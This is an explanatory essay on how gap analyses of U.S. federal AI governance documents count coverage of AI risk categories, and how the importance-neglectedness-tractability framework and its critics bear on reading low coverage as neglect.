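# Telling Neglected AI Risks from Risks Reasonably Given Low Priority

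## What does an AI risk gap analysis measure, and what can an uncovered risk mean?

A gap analysis of AI risks compares a list of risks with a collection of laws, policies or institutions and reports which risks get little or no treatment there. Researchers use it to find risks overlooked in AI governance, the rules and practices by which governments and companies try to keep AI systems from doing harm. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 U.S. federal documents on AI. Of these, 332 mention security weaknesses in AI systems, 9 mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and none mentions the welfare or rights of AI systems themselves.

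The 9 and the 0 may point to risks that still need action, but a risk can also go unmentioned because it is small, because nobody knows what a law against it would achieve, because an older law already covers it, or because the people drafting the documents never thought of it. The sensible response differs in each case, even though the count is the same. It helps to know how researchers arrive at the count before asking which case applies, because several of its oddities come from the method.

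### From a list of risks to a count

The list comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks collected from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). Its taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation or socioeconomic and environmental harm, and 24 narrower risk subdomains. Even the subdomains are broad. "Environmental harm", for example, covers the electricity that data centers use and the materials and carbon footprint of the hardware.

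When the list launched in 2024, its 23 subdomains did not yet include multi-agent risks, one of the two rarest risks, according to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL). AI welfare, the other, was included, but only 2% of the source documents behind the list discussed it. So the two subjects that federal drafters rarely address were also rare, or missing as a category, in specialists' own overviews not long ago.

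The documents come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University maintains. To be included, a text must "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024, *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*). Screeners exclude texts that mention AI only in passing or in a preamble without legal effect. They also exclude general laws, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, although a federal guidance document applying that Act to discriminatory AI would qualify. Among federal texts that meet this rule, the archive aims to include all laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020, all executive orders, and those agency documents that have drawn major popular or scholarly interest (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Documentation*).

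Large bills that mix subjects are divided into conceptually distinct parts, and each part enters the archive as a separate document. The standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense law, which is mostly not about AI but has AI provisions scattered through it.

Out of this archive Hung and colleagues kept the federal documents whose last major activity, for instance introduction or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. They did not read and score the 684 texts by hand. A language model had already done the scoring in an earlier project, which Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, piloted on more than 950 AGORA documents. They first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, as CSET, the Georgetown policy center that took part, reports, and then chose Claude Sonnet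 4.5 for the full archive. For each document the model gives every subdomain one of three scores:

- **1, no coverage:** the document does not mention the risk.
- **2, minimal coverage:** the document mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences and describes no specific measure against it.
- **3, good coverage:** the document describes measures against the risk with clear procedures, typically over a paragraph or more.

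Under the rubric, a document covers a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. A bill that creates an AI oversight board, for example, does not cover "governance failure" unless it also describes how such oversight might fail or become ineffective.

Hung and colleagues turn the scores into two proportions. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a subdomain (score 2 or 3). Depth is the share of those mentioning documents that reach a 3:

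$$\text{breadth} = \frac{n_2 + n_3}{684}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{n_3}{n_2 + n_3}$$

Of the 684 federal AI documents, 259 score a 2 for AI system security and 73 score a 3. Breadth is therefore 332 out of 684, or 48.5%, and depth is 73 out of 332, or 22%. AI system security is the most-mentioned risk on the list, yet only about one document in nine gives detailed measures for it. The table gives the counts at both ends of the list.

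| Risk subdomain | Documents that mention it (of 684) | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *Most mentioned* | | |
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics (AI "races") | 251 | 41 |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| *Least mentioned* | | |
| Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 36 | 7 |
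| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 1 |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Depth distinguishes subdomains that look like equal gaps on breadth alone. Three subdomains just above the bottom five are each mentioned in 38 documents. Exposure to toxic content gets good coverage in 17 of its 38, the highest depth of any subdomain, compared with 10 for AI systems that pursue their own goals against human ones and 2 for environmental harm. Drafters who mention toxic content have a procedure in mind far more often than those who mention environmental harm.

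Depth is uninformative for the subdomains with the fewest mentions. Multi-agent risks have a depth of 11% because one of nine documents discussed them in detail, and a second detailed discussion would double that figure. Hung and colleagues mark every subdomain with 34 or fewer mentions for this reason.

### What the counts contain

Hung and colleagues mostly measure what they call "documentary attention", which counts enacted and proposed texts alike. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the mapping project, classes only 43% of the binding legal texts in AGORA as enacted and 46% as defunct, with the rest still pending. Those figures are for all of AGORA, but the 684 federal documents make up most of it, so a good part of the "coverage" in the table probably consists of failed bills. Whether this is a flaw depends on the question, because a failed bill is good evidence that somebody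 in Congress thought about a risk but gives no protection against it.

Hung and colleagues also acknowledge that every document counts equally, so a narrow provision adds as much to the total as a major executive action. One of their documents is section 14 of a flood observation law, which concerns a hydrology research fellowship at the National Weather Service and treats AI as a possible research priority. Splitting large bills into separate documents makes this worse. In *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam (2025) report that most of the 147 AI-related laws they examined, which Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, came from defense authorization acts. A few very long statutes focused on national security can therefore supply a large share of the enacted "documents". This may partly explain why system security ranks first in the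 table, although nobody seems to have redone the analysis counting each statute once.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that the language model tends to identify coverage that is not there when a text contains governance-related language. A page of the Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns readers not to trust the high rank of "governance failure", because the model does not interpret the category well enough. That subdomain is second in the table and first in the number of documents with good coverage. The known bias inflates counts, so it casts more doubt on the top of the ranking than on the bottom, where it is unlikely to explain a zero. Still, six documents provide little basis for trusting a classifier, and the Initiative described its systematic validation as still in progress on a page that uses a March 2026 snapshot.

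AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort were the three least-covered subdomains in the 2025 pilot, and they hold the same places in the later run on about 1,000 documents and in the federal subset. This agreement is weak confirmation, since all the runs use the same archive and scoring method, but it does show that small changes in the set of documents do not move these three. The fifth-lowest place is less stable. Environmental harm takes it in the full archive and inequality takes it in the federal subset, but their federal counts, 38 and 36 mentions, are too close for the order to be meaningful.

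The count leaves out budgets, staff numbers, enforcement actions, state and local rules, private standards and classified national security documents. Hung and colleagues say their depth score captures how detailed a measure is on paper, not whether it works. For example, if an agency had two hundred inspectors but a two-sentence mandate, its founding document would score a 2, while a bill with three pages of procedure that Congress never funded would score a 3.

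*Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* also criticizes counting "governance inputs" and proposes tracking measures such as the speed of investigations, the rate of enforcement and the adequacy of staffing. The model for this is the Basel Accords, which turn the goal of keeping banks safe into capital requirements that an auditor can check, but nobody has built an equivalent for AI.

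Some gap analyses do consider enforcement. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 prominent instruments from several countries and companies against 29 risk subcategories on a scale from 0 to 3, reserving 3 for provisions backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body. The average score across all 609 instrument-risk pairs was 0.64. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight broad categories, only 2% of the instrument-category pairs scored 3, nearly all of them in the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act. This test is more demanding than the MIT rubric, but it still assesses only the text of each instrument. A provision with an enforcement clause scores 3 whether or not anyone ever uses the clause, and Franklin acknowledges that the scores reflect intent, not efficacy.

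### Neglect, and the reasons for leaving a risk alone

For deciding where to put effort, it is most useful to call a risk neglected if added effort on it would do more good than the same effort does where it is now spent. In everyday speech, the word means only that a risk gets little attention, which the table is enough to show. Suppose a government moves ten people from AI system security to multi-agent risks. Multi-agent risks were neglected relative to security if those ten people prevent more harm in the new job than they would have in the old one. Nine mentions of multi-agent risks against 332 of security don't establish this, but they make it somewhat more plausible, because the first ten people on a problem often find easier things to do than the next ten on a crowded one.

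When the MIT repository launched, Neil Thompson, who heads the MIT research group that leads the project, told MIT CSAIL that the problem to catch would be everyone focusing on one type of risk while "overlooking others of similar importance". Counting documents cannot show whether an overlooked risk is of similar importance, and even similar importance is not quite enough to show that the risk is neglected.

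The opposite of neglect is justified deprioritization: giving a risk little or no dedicated effort for reasons that hold up. Three reasons can.

The first reason is low importance, which means that fully removing the risk would avoid little harm. None of the risks Hung and colleagues track is a good example, but one of the economic sectors they track is. Only 33 of the 684 documents mention accommodation, food and similar services, which Hung and colleagues connect with the slow uptake of AI among small firms in that sector. AI has little opportunity to do harm in a hotel that barely uses it. This reason can stop applying as more firms adopt AI. Hung and colleagues worry that adoption will spread faster than legislators respond, and the flood law with the hydrology fellowship took 664 days to get from proposal to enactment.

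The second reason is low tractability. Tractability means how much of the risk a given proportional increase in effort would remove, and a large risk can still deserve little effort if more effort would barely reduce it. Several of the explanations that Hung and colleagues offer for thin coverage concern tractability. Inequality and the concentration of power are distributive questions, on which it is hard to get many affected parties to agree. Multi-agent risks are new and highly technical, and legal responsibility for an AI agent's actions is still largely unsettled. Some risks need engineering more than legislation. These difficulties may explain why legislators wrote so little, but it is less clear that they justify it, because a risk can be hard for Congress to agree on without being hard to reduce. For example, a research grant or a technical standard might make progress on multi-agent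 risks even while every bill on the subject stalls.

The third reason is that general mechanisms already address the risk. A general mechanism is a law, regulator, liability rule or technical safeguard that reduces a particular AI risk even though it wasn't designed for that risk. Finance and insurance appear in only 93 of the 684 documents, but banks and insurers are subject to many older regulations that AGORA excludes by design. What matters in such a case is the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after existing measures have taken effect. Hung and colleagues are not convinced that it is small in finance. They think general rules may miss problems that AI introduces, such as unexplainable decisions and the manipulation of algorithms, and they keep the sector on their list of areas to investigate.

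Franklin's conclusions show how easily an argument can skip these three reasons. Franklin tells policymakers that the emptiest parts of the matrix, on economic, social and infrastructure risks, represent "the highest marginal return on new governance investment". That is a claim of neglect in the strict sense, and the scores alone cannot support it. Franklin also observes that coverage clusters where institutions already have tools, such as safety evaluations and disclosure rules, while a risk like labor displacement would need labor ministries, schools and social insurance to act together through arrangements that do not exist yet. If this is right, the next unit of effort could well achieve less on labor displacement than on a well-covered risk, at least until someone builds those arrangements. Building them might itself be the high-return investment, but the case for that has to rest on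 estimates of harm and of what effort would achieve, to which the low score adds little.

### Whose gap it is, and whether anyone decided

A gap in one institution is weaker evidence of neglect than a gap in the whole system, since the definition of neglect compares effort across everyone who could act. A legislature may be right to leave a risk to another body that is better placed to deal with it.

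How well covered misalignment appears, meaning the risk that an AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend, depends heavily on whose documents one reads. In the federal documents, the corresponding subdomain has 38 of 684 mentions, close to the bottom. In Franklin's matrix, "Alignment & Control" is the best-covered of eight categories, with an average of 1.04. The categories do not match exactly, but most of the difference is probably because Franklin included the safety policies of AI companies. Anthropic's policy scores 2.3 on alignment, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act. On economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's policy scores 0.3 and Google DeepMind's scores zero. Someone who read only the federal documents would therefore count misalignment as a gap, along with environmental harm, while someone who read only company policies would consider it one of the better-covered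 risks and would miss most of the economic risks.

The federal gap can still be harmful, because the company policies are voluntary and a company can rewrite its own. Each institution may also leave a risk to the others for a reason that seems sound from its own position, with the result that no one addresses it. Hung and colleagues see something similar in their material. Coverage tends to be thin where no one is clearly responsible, and vague texts let actors pass responsibility among themselves.

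Risks often go uncovered without anyone deciding to leave them out. The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that the low counts may come from a lack of attention to these subjects as a whole "rather than a conclusion" about whether they belong in governance documents. The dates support this explanation for multi-agent risks. The federal documents go back to January 2020, almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, while the MIT taxonomy still had no separate category for the risk in 2024. It is unlikely that most drafters of the other 675 documents considered the risk and decided against including it.

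Whether anyone considered a risk and whether leaving it alone was correct are separate questions, and all four combinations can occur.

| | The risk deserved little dedicated effort | The risk deserved more effort |
|---|---|---|
| **The institution weighed the risk and set it aside** | Justified deprioritization | A mistaken decision: the risk is neglected in spite of the review |
| **Nobody at the institution considered the risk** | Right by luck | An oversight: the risk is neglected |

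The lower left cell probably holds more cases than people who compile gap analyses would like. A drafter who wrote a bill on government chatbots in 2020 without considering swarms of interacting agents most likely did no damage, since hardly any such agents were in use. Institutions find it hardest to recognize when they are in the upper right cell. A committee might study AI-assisted fraud carefully, correctly conclude that existing fraud statutes already forbid it, and close the file. But if cheap voice cloning multiplies the number of cases until investigators can follow up only a small fraction of them, closing the file was the wrong decision, despite the committee's careful study.

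An uncovered risk is neglected if there is no good reason to leave it out, even if someone wrote a justification for doing so. A risk that nobody considered may still deserve low priority. Whether anyone considered it matters later, because a recorded reason can be checked again. Suppose a committee set multi-agent risks aside in 2021 because few agents interacted, and recorded that reason. In 2026, anyone could check whether it still held. If nobody had considered the risk, there would be no recorded reason to check, and an omission that was harmless at first could become an oversight without anything prompting a review.

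## How does the importance–neglectedness–tractability framework value an uncovered risk?

Some charitable funders use the ITN framework to decide where extra effort would do the most good. They estimate a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness, and multiply the three to get how much good one more unit of effort would do. A coverage count is at best a rough measure of neglectedness, which is only one of the three factors.

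### From a funder's checklist to a formula

In 2012 GiveWell, a charity evaluator, began looking for a systematic way to choose causes. It guessed that some philanthropists do more good than others mainly because of the causes they pick. The project, GiveWell Labs, became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection*, it chose its first focus areas in 2015 and 2016 by looking for causes that were strong on some combination of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

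80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, worked with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to turn this checklist into quantities that can be multiplied. It first scored tractability, which it calls solvability, on a qualitative scale. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that the organisation then redefined the term as the percentage of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it.

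Funders use the framework to compare whole problem areas before they know what could be done in each. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes the three criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness where a direct estimate is too difficult or error-prone. A risk subdomain such as multi-agent risks is about the right size for this comparison. A single bill is too small, because anyone who can estimate its cost and effects doesn't need the three criteria.

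80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the factors so that their units cancel:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

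Suppose that removing a risk would avoid 1,000 units of harm, that the world spends \$10 million a year on reducing it, and that 1% more spending would remove 0.1% of it. An extra \$100,000 is a 1% increase, so it would remove 0.1% of the risk and avoid one unit of harm.

The same result follows from a little calculus. Let $I$ be the importance of a risk, $R$ the effort now spent on it, and $p(R)$ the share of the risk that this effort removes. The marginal value, meaning the good done by the next unit of effort, is $I$ times the slope of $p$. Multiplying and dividing that slope by $R$ gives the three factors:

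$$\text{marginal value} = I \times \frac{dp}{dR} = I \times \underbrace{R\,\frac{dp}{dR}}_{T} \times \frac{1}{R}$$

Here $T$ is tractability and $1/R$ is neglectedness.

The word "neglectedness" can suggest that people are wrong to ignore the problem. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* proposes using "crowdedness" instead, meaning $R$ itself.

### Why the effort already spent matters

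The amount of effort already spent on a risk helps predict the value of the next unit of effort only if returns diminish. Suppose every extra inspector removes 0.1% of a risk, however many inspectors there already are. With $R = 10$ inspectors, $T$ is 0.01, and with $R = 200$ it is 0.2, but $T/R$ is 0.001 in both cases. The formula still holds, but the rise in $T$ exactly cancels the fall in $1/R$, so knowing only that a risk had few inspectors would not help anyone estimate the value of hiring another.

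Returns usually diminish, and the common assumption is that they are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort removes the same amount of the risk. If going from 10 to 20 people removes 5% of a risk, going from 20 to 40 removes another 5%. In symbols, $p(R)$ is a constant plus $T \ln R$. Its slope is $T/R$, so with $T$ fixed, ten times the effort means one tenth of the marginal value.

Cotton-Barratt, in a series for the Future of Humanity Institute, gives a theoretical reason to expect this in a field with many separate problems. Such a field might have ten problems that take about 1 unit of effort each, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100. If difficulty is unrelated to benefit, each group of ten is worth about the same, but the groups take 10, 100 and 1,000 units to solve. Every tenfold increase in effort therefore gives roughly the same gain. Cotton-Barratt finds approximately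 logarithmic returns both when people start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of effort and when they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them in parallel. The argument requires that difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and that no single breakthrough is worth far more than the rest.

The logarithmic approximation gets worse when the range of difficulties is narrower. Cotton-Barratt modeled 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with people working on all of them in parallel. Under logarithmic returns, marginal value would halve when total effort goes from 1,000 to 2,000 units, but in the model it fell only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 such problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

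The evidence for logarithmic returns comes mostly from research and industry. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict, though other causes may also contribute. He suggests that lobbying for a range of related policy changes might follow the same pattern, but none of his examples tests this. He also expects the pattern to fail at the very start of a field, where the least-covered AI risks probably are. One study he cites counted leading contributors and found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in young ones.

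### Two invented risks

The following example uses invented numbers for two risks, A and B. Tractability, $T$, is 1 for both, since any other shared value would change all the results by the same factor.

| | Importance ($I$) | Effort ($R$) | Marginal value ($I \times T / R$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Risk B, dedicated effort only | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Risk B, with 45 units of protection from general mechanisms | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |

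Suppose risk A has an importance of 100 and receives 200 units of dedicated effort, while risk B has an importance of 10 and receives 5 units. If the value of another unit is importance divided by existing effort, it is worth 0.5 on A and 2 on B. A gap analysis that counted only dedicated effort would correctly show that B receives little, and a reader who also knew the importance of both risks would move resources there. But if liability law and existing regulators already reduce B by as much as 45 units of dedicated effort would, another unit on B is worth only 0.2, and A becomes the better choice. The ranking changes once these general mechanisms supply the equivalent of more than 15 units. How much they supply for real AI risks is an empirical question.

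The correction is misleading unless general mechanisms are counted for both risks. If these mechanisms also gave A the equivalent of 300 units, A's marginal value would fall to 0.2 too, and the two risks would tie.

80,000 Hours usually handles such "indirect effort" differently, counting only direct effort in $R$ and assigning a lower tractability to problems on which most of the useful work happens indirectly. Its example is ageing, where it thinks most progress comes from general biomedical research and little from research on ageing itself. For risk B, this method gives the same answer. Doubling the 5 dedicated units raises total protection from 50 to 55, an increase of 10%, so tractability with respect to dedicated effort is 0.1 instead of 1, and $10 \times 0.1 / 5$ is again 0.2.

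Mistakenly combining the two methods, by taking $R$ from dedicated effort alone and $T$ from a world without other protection, gives 2.0 for a risk worth 0.2. This is easy to do with coverage data because AGORA leaves out general laws. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and let the same protection lower the result twice. This happens if they measure importance as the harm that remains after general mechanisms have acted, but don't measure tractability as a share of that remaining harm.

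The ranking of A and B also depends on how fast returns diminish. A more general assumption is that marginal value is proportional to $1/R^{\eta}$. An exponent $\eta$ of 1 gives logarithmic returns, and a smaller exponent gives a slower decline. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy used an exponent of 0.375 for GiveWell's grants in 2021 and later described returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. The next table keeps A at 0.5 and starts B at 2.0 with 5 units of effort.

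| Returns | Marginal value of B after 45 more units | General protection at which B falls to A's 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ($\eta = 0$) | 2.0 | never |
| $\eta = 0.375$ | 0.84 | about 197 units |
| Square-root ($\eta = 0.5$) | 0.63 | 75 units |
| Logarithmic ($\eta = 1$) | 0.2 | 15 units |

The same 45 units therefore justify leaving B alone if returns are logarithmic, but not if returns follow the square-root pattern that may be typical of young fields. Even with the right curve, people who use this method would consider a fourfold difference small. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems differ about a hundredfold, and it treats differences of up to about thirtyfold as close calls.

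### Dividing by zero

If we measured $R$ by the number of federal documents, AI welfare, which has none, would have an infinite $1/R$ and would outrank every risk that has at least one, however little AI welfare mattered. The same would be true of any other risk with a positive $I$ and $T$ that was added to the list before anyone had legislated on it.

This is a failure of the formula and isn't evidence about AI welfare. A percentage increase from zero is meaningless, so $T$ is undefined at zero. The logarithmic curve also fails, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A commenter on *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* points out that under logarithmic returns, the first thing anyone does about a problem produces infinite good. In reality, the first researcher or regulation removes a limited amount of the risk. The slope $dp/dR$ is finite at zero, and only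 splitting it into $T$ and $1/R$ fails.

80,000 Hours avoids the problem by assuming that the world spends at least \$1 million on any problem, unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise. This is sensible because somebody is usually working on even an obscure problem. But the assumed minimum then determines the result, and a count of zero doesn't help us choose that minimum. A risk with an importance of 10 and a tractability of 1 has a marginal value of 10 if the minimum is 1 unit and 0.2 if it is 50. The first value is twenty times that of risk A, and the second is less than half that of risk A.

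For an empty category, it is better to skip the division and ask what the first serious project would achieve. In *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025), Coefficient Giving reports that the first dollars in a truly neglected field can have an especially large effect. But for lead poisoning, its usual example of a neglected problem, Oehlsen combines low philanthropic spending, about \$10–15 million a year, with an estimate of 900,000 deaths annually and evidence that action works. In Bangladesh, market testing and fines reduced the share of turmeric samples contaminated with lead from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. For AI welfare, the federal count provides neither a comparable estimate of harm nor evidence that action would work.

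### Why good coverage would be uneven

If the next unit of effort does more good on one risk than on another, moving effort to the first risk is an improvement until diminishing returns make the two marginal values equal. Oehlsen describes a hypothetical funder who starts with malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa, uses up the cheapest ways of saving children's lives there, and eventually funds childhood cancer treatment in the United States as well. The malaria program is still much larger.

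Under logarithmic returns, marginal values are equal when $I \times T / R$ is the same for every risk. Each risk should therefore receive effort in proportion to its importance times its tractability:

$$R_i = R_{\text{total}} \times \frac{I_i T_i}{\sum_j I_j T_j}$$

Before any general mechanisms, A and B share 205 units of effort, and the best division gives about 186 to A and 19 to B. The actual division gives A 200 and B 5, which is too little for B. But an even split would lose about seven times as much as the actual division does, relative to the best one. If returns diminish more slowly, the best division is even more lopsided. Under square-root returns, a risk on which effort is ten times as valuable at any given level of resources should receive a hundred times the effort.

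A gap analysis should therefore find uneven coverage even in a government that sets its priorities perfectly. A risk would seem neglected if it received too little effort in proportion to its importance and tractability. Coefficient Giving notes that cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about a hundred times as much research funding. If deaths measured importance and the two diseases were equally tractable, cancer research would deserve about eight times the money, and the rest of the difference would suggest that tuberculosis is underfunded.

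The federal documents mention AI system security 332 times and multi-agent risks 9 times, so applying the framework means asking whether security deserves about 37 times as much effort. If mentions measured effort exactly, multi-agent risks would be neglected relative to security whenever their importance times tractability was more than about 3% of security's. Many people would probably say that multi-agent risks meet this low threshold. But mentions are a poor measure of effort, and even with data in dollars, 80,000 Hours would need a slightly larger difference than 37-fold to be reasonably confident about a ranking.

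The proportional rule applies to total protection, including protection from general mechanisms, which legislators usually can't move from one risk to another. If B has 45 units of general protection and A has none, all 205 dedicated units should go to A, because even then the next unit would be worth 0.49 on A and 0.22 on B. A gap analysis of this ideal allocation would show B as completely uncovered.

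## Which criticisms of the framework change how coverage data should be read?

Most of the framework's critics come from effective altruism, the movement that made it popular, and share its aim of finding where extra effort does the most good. They object to how people use neglectedness. Evaluators can easily count it more than once, and it is of little use unless they know how returns fall as effort increases. The critics were writing about money and careers, but several of their arguments apply even more strongly to counts of laws.

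### One fact in three scores

Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, supports the framework but warns that its three criteria overlap in ordinary use. Neglect can keep a problem important, and it can also keep the problem tractable because the most promising approaches are still untried.

If no federal document mentions a risk, an evaluator can easily count that fact in all three scores. It raises the neglectedness score directly. The evaluator may then also raise the importance score, reasoning that no law restrains the harm, and the tractability score, reasoning that the easy first measures are still available. Suppose two risks are alike except that one receives a tenth of the effort. Under logarithmic returns, another unit of effort on that risk is worth ten times as much. If the evaluator also doubles its importance and triples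 its tractability for the reasons above, the advantage grows to sixtyfold without any new evidence.

Wiblin's remedy for double counting is to rate each factor while holding the others fixed. For every risk on the list, the evaluator asks how important it would be if nobody were working on it, and how tractable it is compared with equally neglected risks. A commenter objected that this splits one judgment about effectiveness into parts and then recombines them, losing information at each step. A better reply is that the formal definitions already prevent double counting, because each factor has its own units and the units cancel. The double-counting criticism therefore applies to informal scoring, which is how most people would read a table of coverage. Readers can avoid this problem by writing down their estimates of importance and tractability before they look at the counts.

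### Problems and measures

Wiblin also points out that the right measure of importance depends on what the money buys. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, began by developing and studying a new approach. At that stage, the relevant number was the one to two billion people who might benefit if the approach worked and spread. Later donations mostly extended a known program, so their importance depended on how poor the next recipients were. Work on AI risks includes the same two kinds. The first reliable test for dangerous interactions between AI agents might be useful wherever people deploy agents, while one more inspector applying that test would protect only the users of the systems inspected. A gap analysis puts both the test and the inspector under "multi-agent risks".

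Dickens (2016) makes this point more broadly in *Evaluation frameworks*, arguing that the three criteria assess problems, but people usually choose between solutions. A legislator, for instance, votes on a bill that would make data centers report their electricity use. Knowing that 38 federal documents mention environmental harm doesn't help the legislator judge whether such reports would reduce it. A problem with more coverage can also have a neglected solution. All 73 documents with detailed measures for AI system security could omit the same cheap and effective safeguard.

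One commenter on Dickens's post suggested applying the three criteria to the best available intervention against each problem. This would correct the mismatch, but someone would first have to identify the best intervention.

Dickens recommends using the framework to get a rough overview, then estimating marginal impact directly as soon as enough is known. Before donating to Raising for Effective Giving, Dickens estimated what the organization had achieved, considered how strong the evidence was, and asked how the effect of new funding would compare with that of past funding.

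A direct estimate for an AI risk might look like this, with invented numbers. A \$2 million research program has a 10% chance of producing a test for harmful agent interactions that developers adopt, and adoption would avoid \$100 million in losses. The expected benefit is \$10 million, or \$5 for each dollar spent. The calculation doesn't include total spending on multi-agent risks or the number of laws that mention them. Other people's effort matters only where it changes the result. For example, a 50% chance that someone else would produce the same test anyway would halve the expected benefit to \$2.50 per dollar.

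If such an estimate is available, it should replace the inference from coverage. The post *Against neglectedness* goes further and argues that the formula adds nothing even when no direct estimate exists. Its middle terms cancel, so one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in the fictional Westeros. The best answer, from a commenter on the post, is that people find the separate factors easier to measure and compare than the value of a marginal dollar. Percentage increases in resources, for example, are useful in the formula because people can look them up. This is a good defense of the whole framework, but a gap analysis measures only one of the factors, and someone still has to estimate the other two.

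### When returns do not fall steadily

Some problems yield almost no benefit until the work is complete. *Against neglectedness* calls them "clustered value problems" and gives eliminating an infectious disease and developing a vaccine as examples. If a vaccine takes 1,000 units of work, all 1,000 are necessary. The first unit is therefore no more valuable than the last, so low existing effort is not a reason to join.

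Cotton-Barratt has an answer for cases in which nobody knows how much work is needed. He argues that the expected benefit of working on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. A simplified case shows why. Suppose a problem needs somewhere between 10 and 10,000 units of effort, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain the true amount. The chance of having solved it after $R$ units is then

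$$P(R) = \frac{\ln(R/10)}{\ln(1000)}$$

The range contains about ten doublings, so each adds about 10 percentage points. Going from 10 to 20 units helps as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000, even though the solution arrives all at once. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), from the same series, derives a formula for benefit per dollar that resembles the three-factor model.

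This reply works well for research on multi-agent risks, where the difficulty could easily vary a thousandfold, but less well for the cost of setting up an inspectorate, which a competent ministry can estimate in advance.

*Against neglectedness* also criticizes the framework for ignoring how steeply returns fall. A commenter on the post gives the example of a village in which each person receives \$2,000 in aid. The first \$1,000 produced 5 units of benefit, the second 4, and the next three would produce 3, 2 and 1, so solving the whole problem is worth 15 units. Doubling aid to \$4,000 would add 5 units, or a third of the total, and an extra \$1,000 is half a doubling. Multiplying the factors gives $15 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2.5$ units, but the extra \$1,000 would actually add 3. The formula underestimates the benefit because it averages the next \$1,000 with the less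 valuable \$1,000 after it.

Measuring tractability from the slope at the current level of effort, instead of from a full doubling, removes this error for small additions. A defender of the framework in the same discussion says it works best when an addition is small compared with existing resources, and thinks this is true of most people's contributions. Additions may not be small for the least-covered AI risks, where the budget of one well-funded program could exceed all current spending.

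*Against neglectedness* also argues that returns fall more slowly on problems that need more work, because there are more easy tasks to use up. Building a robust system of global governance, for example, takes far more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Toxic content and misalignment have the same number of federal mentions. If misalignment needs a hundred times as much work, the same count could mean that most of the easy measures against toxic content have been taken, but few of those against misalignment.

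### When early effort makes later effort worth more

Donny Feng argues that diminishing returns are a reasonable assumption when an intervention's benefits are modular, additive and independent, as with bed nets against malaria. The assumption can fail when a measure becomes more useful as others adopt it, when people get better with practice, or when a lot of money or work is needed before any benefit appears. Passing legislation is one of Feng's examples of the last case.

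A first AI statute has such costs. Drafters have to define the systems it applies to, an agency has to hire and train staff, and courts may have to settle early challenges. In an invented case, these steps cost \$20 million and remove none of the risk. After that, each \$1 million of enforcement removes 1% of the risk until 60% of it is gone, and further enforcement doesn't reduce it any more.

| Situation | Statutes counted | Spent so far | Share of the risk removed by the next \$1 million |
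|---|---|---|---|
| No statute | 0 | \$0 | 0% |
| Statute in force, enforcement about to start | 1 | \$20 million | 1% |
| Statute fully enforced | 1 | \$80 million | 0% |

The count does not show whether a risk is in the second situation, where more money is most useful, or the third, where it is useless. If a legislature already has one well-enforced statute on a risk, it may not need another, even if other risks have more coverage. In the first situation, the right decision depends on how much someone can commit. A funder with \$1 million should spend it on another risk, but a government prepared to spend the full \$80 million would remove an average of 0.75% of the risk per million.

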